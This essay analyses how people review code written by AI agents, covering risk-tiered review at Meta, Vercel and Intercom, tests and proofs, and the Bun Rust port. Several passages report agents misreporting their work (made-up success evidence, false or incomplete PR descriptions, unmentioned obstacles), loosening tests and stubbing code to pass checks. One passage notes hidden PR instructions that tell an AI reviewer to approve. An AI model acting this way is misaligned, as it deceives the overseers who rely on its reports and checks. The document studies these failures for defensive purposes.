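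*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent PRs on GitHub in 2025. They approved the PR in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approvals of human-written PRs in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

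Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults approve more and comment less. The study didn't measure code quality, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The decline extends beyond AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for PRs made with AI and to 46% for other PRs. People may be reading all PRs less closely, or AI reviewers may have taken over the routine comments.

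Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. But rotation can bring in reviewers who don't know the module, and they miss more defects than those who do, according to research cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026). A team could limit the rotation to people who already know the code.

### How people review agents' changes on GitHub

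*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 PRs made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 475 of them (83.8%), compared with 91.0% of human-written PRs by the same developers. Of the 475, 54.9% were merged without further commits, close to the 58.5% for human-written PRs.

Of the 214 merged PRs that needed changes, 102 received bug fixes, so about one in five of all merged PRs had a bug that somebody caught before merging. In one case, a failed file operation had produced only a warning, and the revision made the program stop. Claude helped write about a third of the revision commits, so people didn't do all the repairs by hand. The models used for these PRs are now far out of date.

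Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied who reviews agent PRs. Of 33,596 agent PRs in popular repositories, 61.4% had no recorded review.

| Reviewed PRs | Agents only | People and agents | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all repositories studied | 58.8% | 31.1% | 10.1% |
| Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | 57.6% | 34.3% | 8.1% |
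| Human-written, repositories with both kinds | 52.9% | 21.9% | 25.2% |

In repositories with both agent-written and human-written PRs, people commented on about 30% of each. But 25.9% of their comments on agent-written PRs were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a style error, compared with 1.6% on human-written PRs. A reviewer may write such an instruction after reading the change carefully, or may just be passing on an error message. A team that uses the number of human comments to measure oversight should therefore count these instructions separately.

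The remaining human comments in Duma and colleagues' data also include ones like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the share that evaluates code is lower than it seems. But the study counted a PR as unreviewed if nobody commented, even if someone had read it carefully and approved it.

### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* claimed to apply stricter standards to AI-written PRs. Each respondent answered the same questions about both kinds.

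| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks the change if a part remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves it and notes the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Rewrites some of the difficult logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |

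Respondents were also more likely to run or inspect tests for difficult logic in AI-written PRs (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%), but fewer considered tests enough to approve an AI-written PR. This caution is reasonable because an agent that misunderstands the task can build the same misunderstanding into its tests. In the refund example, a passing test shows only that the retry has some number.

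People may not act as they say they do. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited in the survey, 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This suggests that simpler changes may protect a team from incorrect code more than its reviewers' stated suspicion of AI does.

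### What public repositories leave out

Researchers can study only the agent PRs they can identify. Watanabe and colleagues searched for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", so they missed PRs from which developers had deleted it. They also dropped 176 agent PRs because they couldn't find enough similar human-written PRs by the same people, which probably skewed the sample toward established contributors.

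Developers also discard poor attempts before anyone else sees them. Of the 567 PRs in that study, 261 (46%) were merged without revision. If developers had discarded four in ten attempts before opening a PR, only 28% of all attempts would have been merged without revision. The 46% figure could also be too low for a company's private code, because popular projects may attract careless agent PRs from strangers and private code would not.

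The studies by Yu, Duma and Mazloomzadeh and their colleagues also all use AIDev, a collection of agent PRs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples. Because the PRs are from 2025, none of the studies shows how people review the work of current models.

### Why an agent's summary is not proof

The model that writes the code usually also writes the summary, with the same history in its context. If it wrongly treated its retries as safe when writing the code, it will probably describe them as safe in the summary. More seriously, some summaries include made-up evidence of success, as Zhao and colleagues found in failed runs.

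Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 agent PRs, also from AIDev. They found a clear mismatch in 1.7% of the PRs, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. They classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of these, the description claimed changes the agent had not made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes the agent had made.

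The 1.7% comes from the researchers' automatic score, which caught only about 55% of the mismatches in a sample that people had checked and raised some false alarms, so the figure is not an error rate for agents' claims. The score mainly compared the wording and length of a description with the kinds and amount of code that had changed. "Adds item refunds with safe retries" would probably have passed, because the change does contain refunds and retries.

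Omissions are harder to catch than false claims because they give the reviewer nothing to check. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

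It is therefore worth telling an agent to list everything it could not do, did not run or replaced with a substitute. This makes omissions less likely but doesn't rule them out. For any claim that matters, the reviewer should look at the continuous integration output, which the agent doesn't write, and check that the tests cover the claim.

### What to attach to a change

Two surveys asked reviewers what helps most. *Plausible Is Not Enough* asked for the two most useful things to receive with an AI-written PR, and *Level Up!* asked for the two most helpful strategies that respondents' teams had tried. The questions were worded differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

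| Attachment | *Plausible Is Not Enough* | *Level Up!* |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the change and its constraints | 47.7% | 26% |
| A minimal example of the fault, or a test written before the fix | 37.7% | Not asked |
| A note of what AI wrote and what a person edited | 35.6% | 10% |
| A person's statement that they can explain and maintain the change | 33.9% | Not asked |
| Measurements, where the change affects speed or cost | 21.8% | Not asked |
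| Confirmation that the author has reviewed the change | Not asked | 27% |

The 10% refers to a broader item that also included the author's understanding of the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, only 12.6% of respondents chose a named maintenance owner, far fewer than chose a statement from someone who can explain the code. Reviewers seem to care more about having someone who can answer questions than about having a named owner. An agent can draft the statement, but the person has to read the change before agreeing to the statement.

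The evidence for three other attachments is less direct. A list of changed or deleted tests, with a reason for each, would have exposed the loosened refund test in seconds. OpenAI's result suggests including a list of obstacles and skipped steps, and the experiments on file position suggest including a reading order with the riskiest files first. The reviewer should still glance at the full list of files, because an agent that has overlooked a risk in a file will place that file too late in the order.

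All of this should fit on one screen, because a long description adds to what the reviewer has to read. The median description in the Claude Code PRs that Watanabe and colleagues studied was 355 words long, compared with 56 for human-written PRs. For the refund change, it would probably have been enough to give the three criteria with a test beside each, a link to the test run, one line about the loosened test, and the name of someone who can explain the retries.

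## Deciding which changes need a human reader

Risk tiering means sorting changes by expected harm so that only some need a human reader. The refund change justified forty minutes of review because an overlooked fault would have refunded customers twice. Spending that long on a corrected button label would mostly waste the reviewer's time.

Many reviewers already decide informally which changes to read closely. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 57% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they look at within a PR, and 36% said they increasingly matched their attention to the risk. Some reviewers used to judge risk by who wrote the code, but one interviewee now reviews every PR as closely as an intern's, because people may not have written or understood the code they submit. A written policy can instead judge risk by what the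 change touches.

### When reading is worth the time

A person should read a change when

chance of a fault × chance that the reader catches it × cost if it escapes > cost of reading

Suppose reading a change takes 20 minutes, the reader catches half of all faults, and an uncaught fault takes 40 hours (2,400 minutes) to deal with. Reading the change is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 20/(0.5 × 2,400), or about 1.7%. The table applies the same rule to four changes in an online shop, with invented times and fault rates and a 50% catch rate throughout.

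| Change | Reading time | Cost of an escaped fault | Threshold | Chance of a fault | Read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording in the help pages | 3 min | 1 hour | 10% | 1% | No |
| New filter on the orders page | 20 min | 10 hours | 6.7% | 4% | No |
| Refunds for single items | 40 min | 200 hours | 0.7% | 5% | Yes |
| Staff permissions | 30 min | 500 hours | 0.2% | 2% | Yes |

The filter is more likely to contain a fault than the permissions change, but only the permissions change needs a reader.

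The estimate of time lost to an escaped fault has to be an average that includes rare disasters. If 99 faults take two hours each and the hundredth takes 3,802, the average is 40 hours. A team that looked only at typical faults would estimate two hours and set the threshold at 33% instead of 1.7%.

The catch rate should count only faults that tests and other automatic checks would miss. If a hurried reader catches 10% of those, the threshold rises to 8.3%. The higher threshold could be a reason to stop reading such changes or to read them properly, and the formula doesn't determine which.

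The 20-minute figure for reading a change also needs adjusting. It should be higher when reviewers have a backlog, because each reading delays other changes. But reading also teaches the reviewer about the code. If that learning is worth 10 of the 20 minutes, the threshold falls to 0.8%.

Fault rates differ widely between companies. At Meta, about two in a thousand diffs (Meta's word for PRs) cause outages, according to *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026). *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) puts the figure at about 5% of commits at Amazon's Prime Video. If reading catches half of all faults and each fault caught saves 40 hours, the average change would justify 2.4 minutes of reading at Meta's rate and an hour at Prime Video's.

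Both figures leave out faults too small to count as incidents. They also cover only changes that had presumably already passed some review. If reviewers had caught half of the dangerous changes, the rate before review would have been twice as high. A team therefore needs its own numbers, even if they are rough.

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes

Meta uses risk tiering on a very large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year and that AI agents accounted for over 80% of that rise. The number of significant lines per diff that a person landed (merged) rose by 105.9%. If both figures describe the same developers, each produced about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

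Meta's answer, described in May 2026, is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). It approves and lands some diffs without a human reader and sends the rest to people. A diff written by software goes through these steps:

1. Source class. Some diffs come from scripts that make a fixed change, such as replacing an old function call everywhere. Engineers approve such a script once, and its diffs skip the risk score and the AI review. If a script uses a language model, RADAR checks every diff. It also checks every diff from RACER, an agent that follows stored prompts called runbooks for jobs such as removing unused code.
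2. Track record. Each RACER runbook needs a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed diffs. The other source classes don't need this record, but engineers vet them before they join.
3. Eligibility gates. RADAR excludes open-source code, code subject to financial-reporting law and anything that requires an additional review. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.
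4. Diff Risk Score. A model estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident and ranks it against others. Trusted runbooks can land diffs from the safest 50%, and other sources only from the safest 20%.
5. AI review decision. A language model reads the code and sorts each change into safe types, such as added tests, or risky ones, such as a possible security hole. It accepts the diff only if every change is of a safe type and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
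6. Deterministic checks. Ordinary software checks conditions with a definite answer, such as whether the required tests have passed. Some of these checks run before the AI review.
7. Daily caps. Each runbook can land between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, depending on its record.
8. Delayed landing. An approved diff waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

The caps limit how many faulty diffs a mistake can produce. If a runbook goes wrong and nobody notices for two days, a cap of 10 diffs a day allows up to 20 faulty ones, while a cap of 2,000 allows up to 4,000.

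The default is stricter for diffs written by people, which must rank among the safest 5%. Those that pass can land immediately, and a person reads them afterwards. If a diff also meets further criteria, nobody has to read it. Each part of Meta can change the thresholds, and one has in effect switched off the risk score for software-written diffs and relies on the AI review.

The track record is weaker evidence than it seems. PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, counts how often people approve its agent's PRs without changes, but points out that this count can't distinguish excellent work from work nobody examined. A RACER runbook could likewise have a low rejection rate because reviewers skim its diffs. Once its diffs land without review, people have few chances to reject them, so the rate is a poor measure of recent quality.

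### What RADAR's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 (62%). Its diffs were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so the safest half of diffs could qualify instead of the safest quarter. The approval rate then reached 60.31%.

Adams and colleagues conclude that relaxing the threshold did not reduce safety. However, they give no approval rate from before the change, and they report a single incident rate for all 535,290 diffs, which could hide an increase in incidents after the change.

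The comparison with other diffs also can't show that automated review is as safe as human review, because Meta chose low-risk diffs for automation. They would probably have caused fewer incidents even if people had reviewed all of them. The risk score gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Applied to 100,000 diffs at Meta's rate of two incidents per thousand, with 20 minutes per reading and a 50% catch rate, this gives:

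| Group | Diffs | Incidents | Incident rate | Reading time per incident caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | 56 hours |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 80 | 0.09% | 750 hours |

A flagged diff is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. If an incident takes 400 hours to deal with, the flagged diffs are clearly worth reading and the others aren't. But the unflagged diffs together still cause 40% of the incidents, though each is low risk.

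The 60% may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues say the model catches "over 40%" at the same setting, which would make flagged diffs about six times as risky as the others. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version caught only 27.9%, but the half of diffs it ranked as riskier still accounted for 84.6% of serious incidents, making them 5.5 times as risky as the other half. RADAR also applies the eligibility gates and favours simple jobs such as removing unused code. Selection could therefore explain much of the fiftyfold difference, though nobody has measured how much.

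The fractions also depend on which diffs Meta counts. Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If every revert and incident came from a diff that RADAR did land, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be just over half that of other diffs, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 that of other diffs.

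Experts at Meta examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Reading these diffs might still have caught smaller faults. The experts were also judging with hindsight, and they worked for the company that built the system.

The paper also claims that RADAR reduces the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring it to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs take over 330% longer, which would be a reduction of about 77%. The paper's other figure, a 35% fall in the time diffs spend in review, is possible. Meta would learn more about safety by sending a random share of eligible diffs to human reviewers and comparing the results.

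### A comparison within the low-risk tier

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a simpler policy at Vercel, a web-hosting company. A language model labels each PR high or low risk. Changes that affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and need a human reviewer. Styling, documentation, tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) can merge without one.

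Vercel compared low-risk PRs with and without review. None of the 671 unreviewed PRs was reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 reviewed PRs. This is a fairer comparison than Meta's because both groups had the same low-risk label, but engineers chose which PRs to have reviewed and may have picked the harder ones. The difference could also be due to chance. If the true revert rate were 0.39% in both groups, a set of 671 PRs would have no reverts about 7% of the time.

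The effect on the remaining reviews may matter more. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 PRs a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk PRs in which a reviewer raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel promotes its own AI products in this account, and the mix of PRs may have changed, but the result fits the idea that people read better when they have less to read. Reviewers can still miss things. During the trial, only one rollback followed an incident, and it involved a PR that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

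Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* offers weaker evidence. The company merges 19% of its PRs without a human reviewer and reports a revert rate of 0.53% for backend code written by AI, against 5.39% for code written by people. But these rates compare code by who wrote it, not by who reviewed it. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's PRs, so the code that people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

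### Predicting how long a change will take to review

The threshold rule also needs an estimate of reading time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could predict review effort from what is visible when a PR opens. The study used 33,707 agent PRs from the AIDev collection. The model's inputs included the number of lines and files changed, the file types and whether the description included a plan. A PR counted as high effort if its total number of reviews and comments was in the top fifth.

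Dao and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random high-effort PR above a random PR that isn't high-effort. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | Later PRs | Repositories the model had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| All details available at opening | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Size alone | 0.93 | 0.65 |

In repositories the model was trained on, the size of a PR predicts review effort nearly as well as everything else the model uses. A team could therefore start by counting changed lines instead of running the model. A team that did use the model, and reviewed the 20% of PRs it ranked highest, would find 69% of the high-effort ones.

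These predictions don't directly show whether a change is faulty. A one-line change to a permission check can be quick to read but dangerous to get wrong. The measure also counts comments rather than review time, so a PR that someone read carefully without commenting appears to have taken no effort. Dao and colleagues warn that size limits can penalise necessary large changes, and suggest exceptions for PRs linked to an agreed issue.

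Reading only the riskiest part of a change could save reviewers time. Liu and colleagues highlighted the two blocks of code that received the most attention in Meta's risk model. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and in 54% of cases they included the lines that caused an outage. If reading only these blocks takes 26% as long as a full reading and catches 54% as many outages, the 1.7% threshold falls to about 0.8%, so a partial reading may be worthwhile for some changes that don't justify a full one. In practice, the saving would be smaller because a reviewer needs to read some of the surrounding code to understand the highlighted lines.

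### Changes from strangers

An open-source maintainer who receives a PR from a stranger has a different choice. At a company, an unread low-risk change gets merged. Here it gets closed or left waiting, so reading is worthwhile when

chance that the change is worth merging × its value to the project > cost of reading

If a useful change saves the maintainers two hours and a review takes 30 minutes, at least one PR in four must be worth merging for reviews to save as much time as they take. Agents make PRs easy to produce, which can push the share below one in four. Maintainers can raise it again by asking for evidence before they read a PR.

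In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners what they wanted to see before they started reviewing an AI-written PR. Passing tests or other automatic checks mattered to 66.5%, a clear description to 56.9%, and evidence that a known person would maintain the code to 41.8%. Only 19.2% applied the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote the PR. The paper appears to use the same survey as *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

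When respondents suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay to maintain it, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and 38.1% wanted the issue discussed before any PR. Only 12.6% would close a PR that looked like unedited AI output. Newcomers could earn trust by how they behaved during review. A professional response to feedback carried great weight with 82.4% of respondents, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

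This seems fairer than judging people by reputation, because a newcomer can meet the conditions immediately. Rahman and colleagues argue that treating contributors differently can be fair, provided they learn what is missing and can try again. But the burden still falls partly on honest newcomers. The paper cites research by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. The difference may reflect worse PRs, stricter maintainers or both.

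Hora and Robbes, also cited in the paper, found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure, though disclosure alone doesn't make anyone responsible for the code.

The survey also casts doubt on treating refactoring as a sign of safety, as RADAR and Vercel both do. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For refactoring that supposedly leaves behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were willing when a person had written it and 19.7% when AI had, the largest gap among eight types of change. Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship, because the two questions differed slightly. Refactoring is safe only if behaviour stays the same, so a team should require tests of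 that behaviour before putting refactoring in the unread tier.

### Should every change have a human reviewer?

Organisations disagree about which changes need human review. *Level Up!* cites guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP that require human review of every PR. It also quotes instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid human code review.

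Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* that the common practice of requiring people to review code written by agents cannot last. He thinks agents can produce plausible code with subtle faults that people are unlikely to find by reading a diff. Reviewers then approve the code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their review offers little assurance. He expects longer review queues to increase the pressure to skim.

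Monperrus's economic argument fits the threshold rule. As AI reviewers catch more faults, fewer remain for a person to find, but the person's time costs as much as before. He believes human review of routine changes already costs more than it is worth. He would keep it for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so in practice he too proposes risk tiering.

Vercel's records partly support this. Before the trial, 52% of approvals at Vercel had no comment, and people approved 18% of PRs within five minutes. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a precedent in compilers. When checking every machine instruction became impractical, engineers used proofs and systematic tests of the compiler instead. The comparison has limits because a request in English leaves gaps, while a program specifies exactly what the compiler should do.

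The evidence that agents already review as well as people is much weaker. Monperrus relies mainly on benchmarks of agents fixing bugs and on tests of automated review comments. He acknowledges that without a controlled comparison of agents and people, claims about which is better "rest on proxy evidence". The evidence for his prediction that mandatory review will decay is mixed. Substantive review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, but review became slower and more thorough at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from practitioners' writing that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

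Another objection is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Monperrus suggests requiring agreement between several different models, which helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. He lists how often they fail together as an open question.

Someone could also hide instructions in a PR that tell the AI reviewer to approve it. Monperrus accepts that nobody has fully solved this. Vercel limits the damage by giving its classifier no tools and only two possible answers, and it never automatically approves PRs from first-time contributors.

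Another objection is that people need to judge whether a change fits the system's long-term design. Monperrus replies that this belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. That answer depends on teams holding those discussions, but in *Level Up!* more respondents agreed than disagreed that authors now discuss design with them less before opening a PR. If a team stops reviewing changes that affect the design, it may lose its only discussion of that design.

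Removing review also removes a way of learning. In *Level Up!*, 62% of respondents agreed that their review interactions felt less like mentoring than before AI, while 19% disagreed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding less of the code. Most of their advantage disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent. At Vercel, people still chose to review 43% of low-risk PRs, though 70% of those reviews contained no comments.

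Someone can still be accountable for a change that no human reviewed. At Intercom, the engineer who ships a change remains responsible for it and watches it in production, whether a person or a machine approved it. A change that an agent starts and merges by itself has no such engineer, so each automated source of changes needs a named owner.

The case against mandatory review is strong for routine changes that are easy to undo and that reviewers already approve without comment. It is much weaker where a fault can do lasting harm or where review is the only time anyone thinks about the design. The evidence doesn't support a blanket rule that people must read every change or that they must read none.

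### Writing and testing the policy

A team can begin by grouping its merged changes from the past six months by what they touched, then recording the reverts, incidents and follow-up fixes for each group, with a rough estimate of the harm done. Most teams will have too few serious faults to estimate a rate for every group, so they will have to rely partly on judgement.

For the online shop, a first version could look like this:

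| Tier | Changes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read before merging | Payments, permissions, deletions, stored data, new architecture, anything touching over 100 files | A person who knows the code reads the whole change |
| Read in part, or after merging | New features that are easy to switch off, refactoring with good tests | A person reads the riskiest files |
| No reader required | Wording, styling, new tests, removal of unused code by a proven source | Automatic checks, AI review and a delay before merging |

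Wherever possible, fixed rules should decide which changes go in the top tier. Vercel's classifier labels 8% of security changes low risk, so the company also requires human review for protected files and for any PR that changes 100 files or more. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* recommends a separate check on routing decisions, because a dangerous change in the wrong tier skips the review meant to catch it.

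The policy should first run without affecting anything. Vercel labelled PRs silently and spent about three weeks adjusting the classifier, then showed the labels to engineers and let them report mistakes. After that, it began letting low-risk PRs merge without review. Vercel also decided in advance to end the trial if the revert rate exceeded three times its usual 1.7%.

A trial with no faults is good evidence of a low fault rate only if it covers enough changes. If no faults appear in n changes, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the 95% upper limit). A team needs about 180 clean changes to show that the rate is below the 1.7% threshold, and about 1,500 to show that it is below two in a thousand. Twenty clean changes show only that the rate is probably below 15%. The changes must also have been live long enough for faults to appear, and somebody has to examine a random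 sample of the unread ones, because faults may otherwise go unnoticed.

A team can spot some problems by looking at the PRs in each tier. If many PRs touch just under 100 files, authors or their agents may be splitting work to avoid a human reader. If reviewers approve nearly everything in the top tier without comment, the tier may be too broad, or they may have stopped reading. If one type of low-risk change often needs a fix within days, the team should move that type up a tier until they know why.

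## Using tests, proofs and AI reviewers in place of reading

A team that merges a change without reading it still needs some reason to believe it works. Tests, machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers can each provide part of that reason. Someone still has to decide what to test, what to prove or what the reviewer should look for, but that usually takes much less reading than reviewing the code.

### Four kinds of test

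Suppose the online shop needs a function that splits a refund across the items in an order. An example test gives the function one input and compares the result with an answer that someone worked out beforehand. For example, splitting €9 across three equal items should give €3 each. A pass shows that the function handles that case. Code that rounds every share down to a whole cent also passes, but it splits €10 into three shares of €3.33 and loses a cent. Agents can write example tests easily, so the main work is checking that the expected answers are right.

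A property-based test states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates many inputs to try to break it. If the rule is that the shares add up to the refund, the tool would soon try an amount like €10 and expose the fault. The person no longer has to think of the awkward case, but must still state enough rules. For example, a function that assigns the whole refund to the first item would pass this test. Adding a rule that equal items get shares within a cent of each other would catch that mistake.

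Random inputs can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, the chance that n random tries all miss it is 0.999^n, which is 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.7% after 5,000. Random tries would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only for one order number among billions.

When a working program already exists, a team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers, and a person reads only the differences. If the outputs match, the new version behaves like the old one on those inputs, including any faults they share. This comparison can't check a feature that the old program didn't have.

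All these tests are weaker evidence if the agent can see them, because it can keep changing the code until they pass. Even if it isn't trying to game the tests, it may fix only the cases they cover. A held-out check is a test or measurement that the agents doing the work can neither see nor change. Suppose someone writes 100 acceptance tests and hides 20 of them, and the agent's code passes all 80 visible tests but only 14 of the hidden ones. The true pass rate is probably nearer 70% than 100%, though with only 20 hidden tests it could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The agent can fix the six failures once it sees them, but those tests are then no longer held out, and somebody has to write new ones.

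### A million new lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used agents, with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun had repeated memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it, and Rust's compiler catches many of these before the program runs.

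The old Zig code made the work much easier to check. It defined what each file should do, so the agents translated it file by file, changing its behaviour as little as possible. The team had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. After a trial on 3 of the 1,448 files, up to 64 agents worked at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for faults and another applied the fixes. When the agents first tried to compile the code in its final structure, they got about 16,000 errors, which they used as their work list. They then worked through the failing tests. Two days after the first full run in continuous integration, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

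Sumner merged just over a million new lines on May 14, after the whole test suite had passed on all six platforms. On one Linux system, the suite ran almost 1.4 million checks. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running. The agents' work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

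Reading a million lines at the pace of the refund review (300 lines in 40 minutes) would take more than 2,200 hours. Sumner instead read the guide, the agents' output and "a lot of the code" next to the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

When he found a recurring problem, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. For example, agents had replaced functions with empty stand-ins to make some of the code compile. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

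### What the tests missed

By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Many came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, code inside an assertion (a built-in check that something is true) runs in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent that the agents chose leaves that code out of the version users receive. One assertion contained a step needed to reload edited files, so reloading worked in developers' builds but sometimes failed for users. Teams should therefore run their tests on the build they release.

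Another regression came from a temporary value that an agent never replaced. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

The code also passed its tests with a lot of work unfinished. Three weeks after the merge, Sumner's pull request *Resolve the audited TODO(port)/TODO(b2)/PORT NOTE backlog* (2026) dealt with 2,327 notes that agents had left in the code. Most were out of date or only needed rewording, but about 495 led to a code fix or an overdue check. Before one of the fixes, the function for opening a web address did not start the program that opens it. Another 101 notes stayed in the code for later work because Sumner considered the changes too risky to make in bulk.

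Sumner wrote in July that, at the time of the merge, he was not yet confident enough to release the new version. The first stable release came on August 20, 98 days after the merge. According to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Sumner had announced it for July 7, and the project had over 5,000 open PRs shortly before the release. The team added many features during those months, so the port explains only part of the delay.

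Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 15 fixes for regressions in the August release. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less end too early. The notes don't show which regressions came from the port and which from the new features.

The port also fixed problems. The cloud company Prisma ran a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version never used more than roughly 118 MiB in all 4,096 rounds. Prisma's database connections also recovered after a pause, which they had not done before.

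In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to relying on the tests and asks why a suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop". Kelley overlooks what Sumner and the AI reviewers read, but is right that passing the suite can't show that the new code is free of faults. A port only has to behave like the old program, but the 19 regressions show that the tests didn't fully check even that.

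Rust's compiler checks for the kind of memory fault that the tests had missed, but it can't fully check memory use in the roughly 4% of the new code that is in blocks marked "unsafe". The team has also added continuous fuzzing, a form of property-based testing in which the rule is usually that the program must not crash. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers (the parts that interpret files) 100 billion times, leading to about 15 PRs, which people review.

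Only a few changes come with such a complete reference to check against. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports that a type checker translated from an existing one passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests. Bun also aims to behave like Node.js, an older program for the same purpose, and the release notes for *Bun 1.4* (2026) report that it now passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests. It passes 403 of 415 tests for the web server module but only 22 of 110 for the debugging module. The people who wrote these tests had no part in Bun, so they are unlikely to share its agents' misunderstandings. However, the agents can read the tests, so the tests aren't held-out checks.

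### Proofs replace the code with a stated property

A proof can cover every possible input, which tests almost never can. Someone first states a property in a precise language such as Lean, which people use for both programs and mathematics. An agent then writes a step-by-step proof that the code has this property, and a small program checks each step. Nobody has to trust the agent or read its proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow logically.

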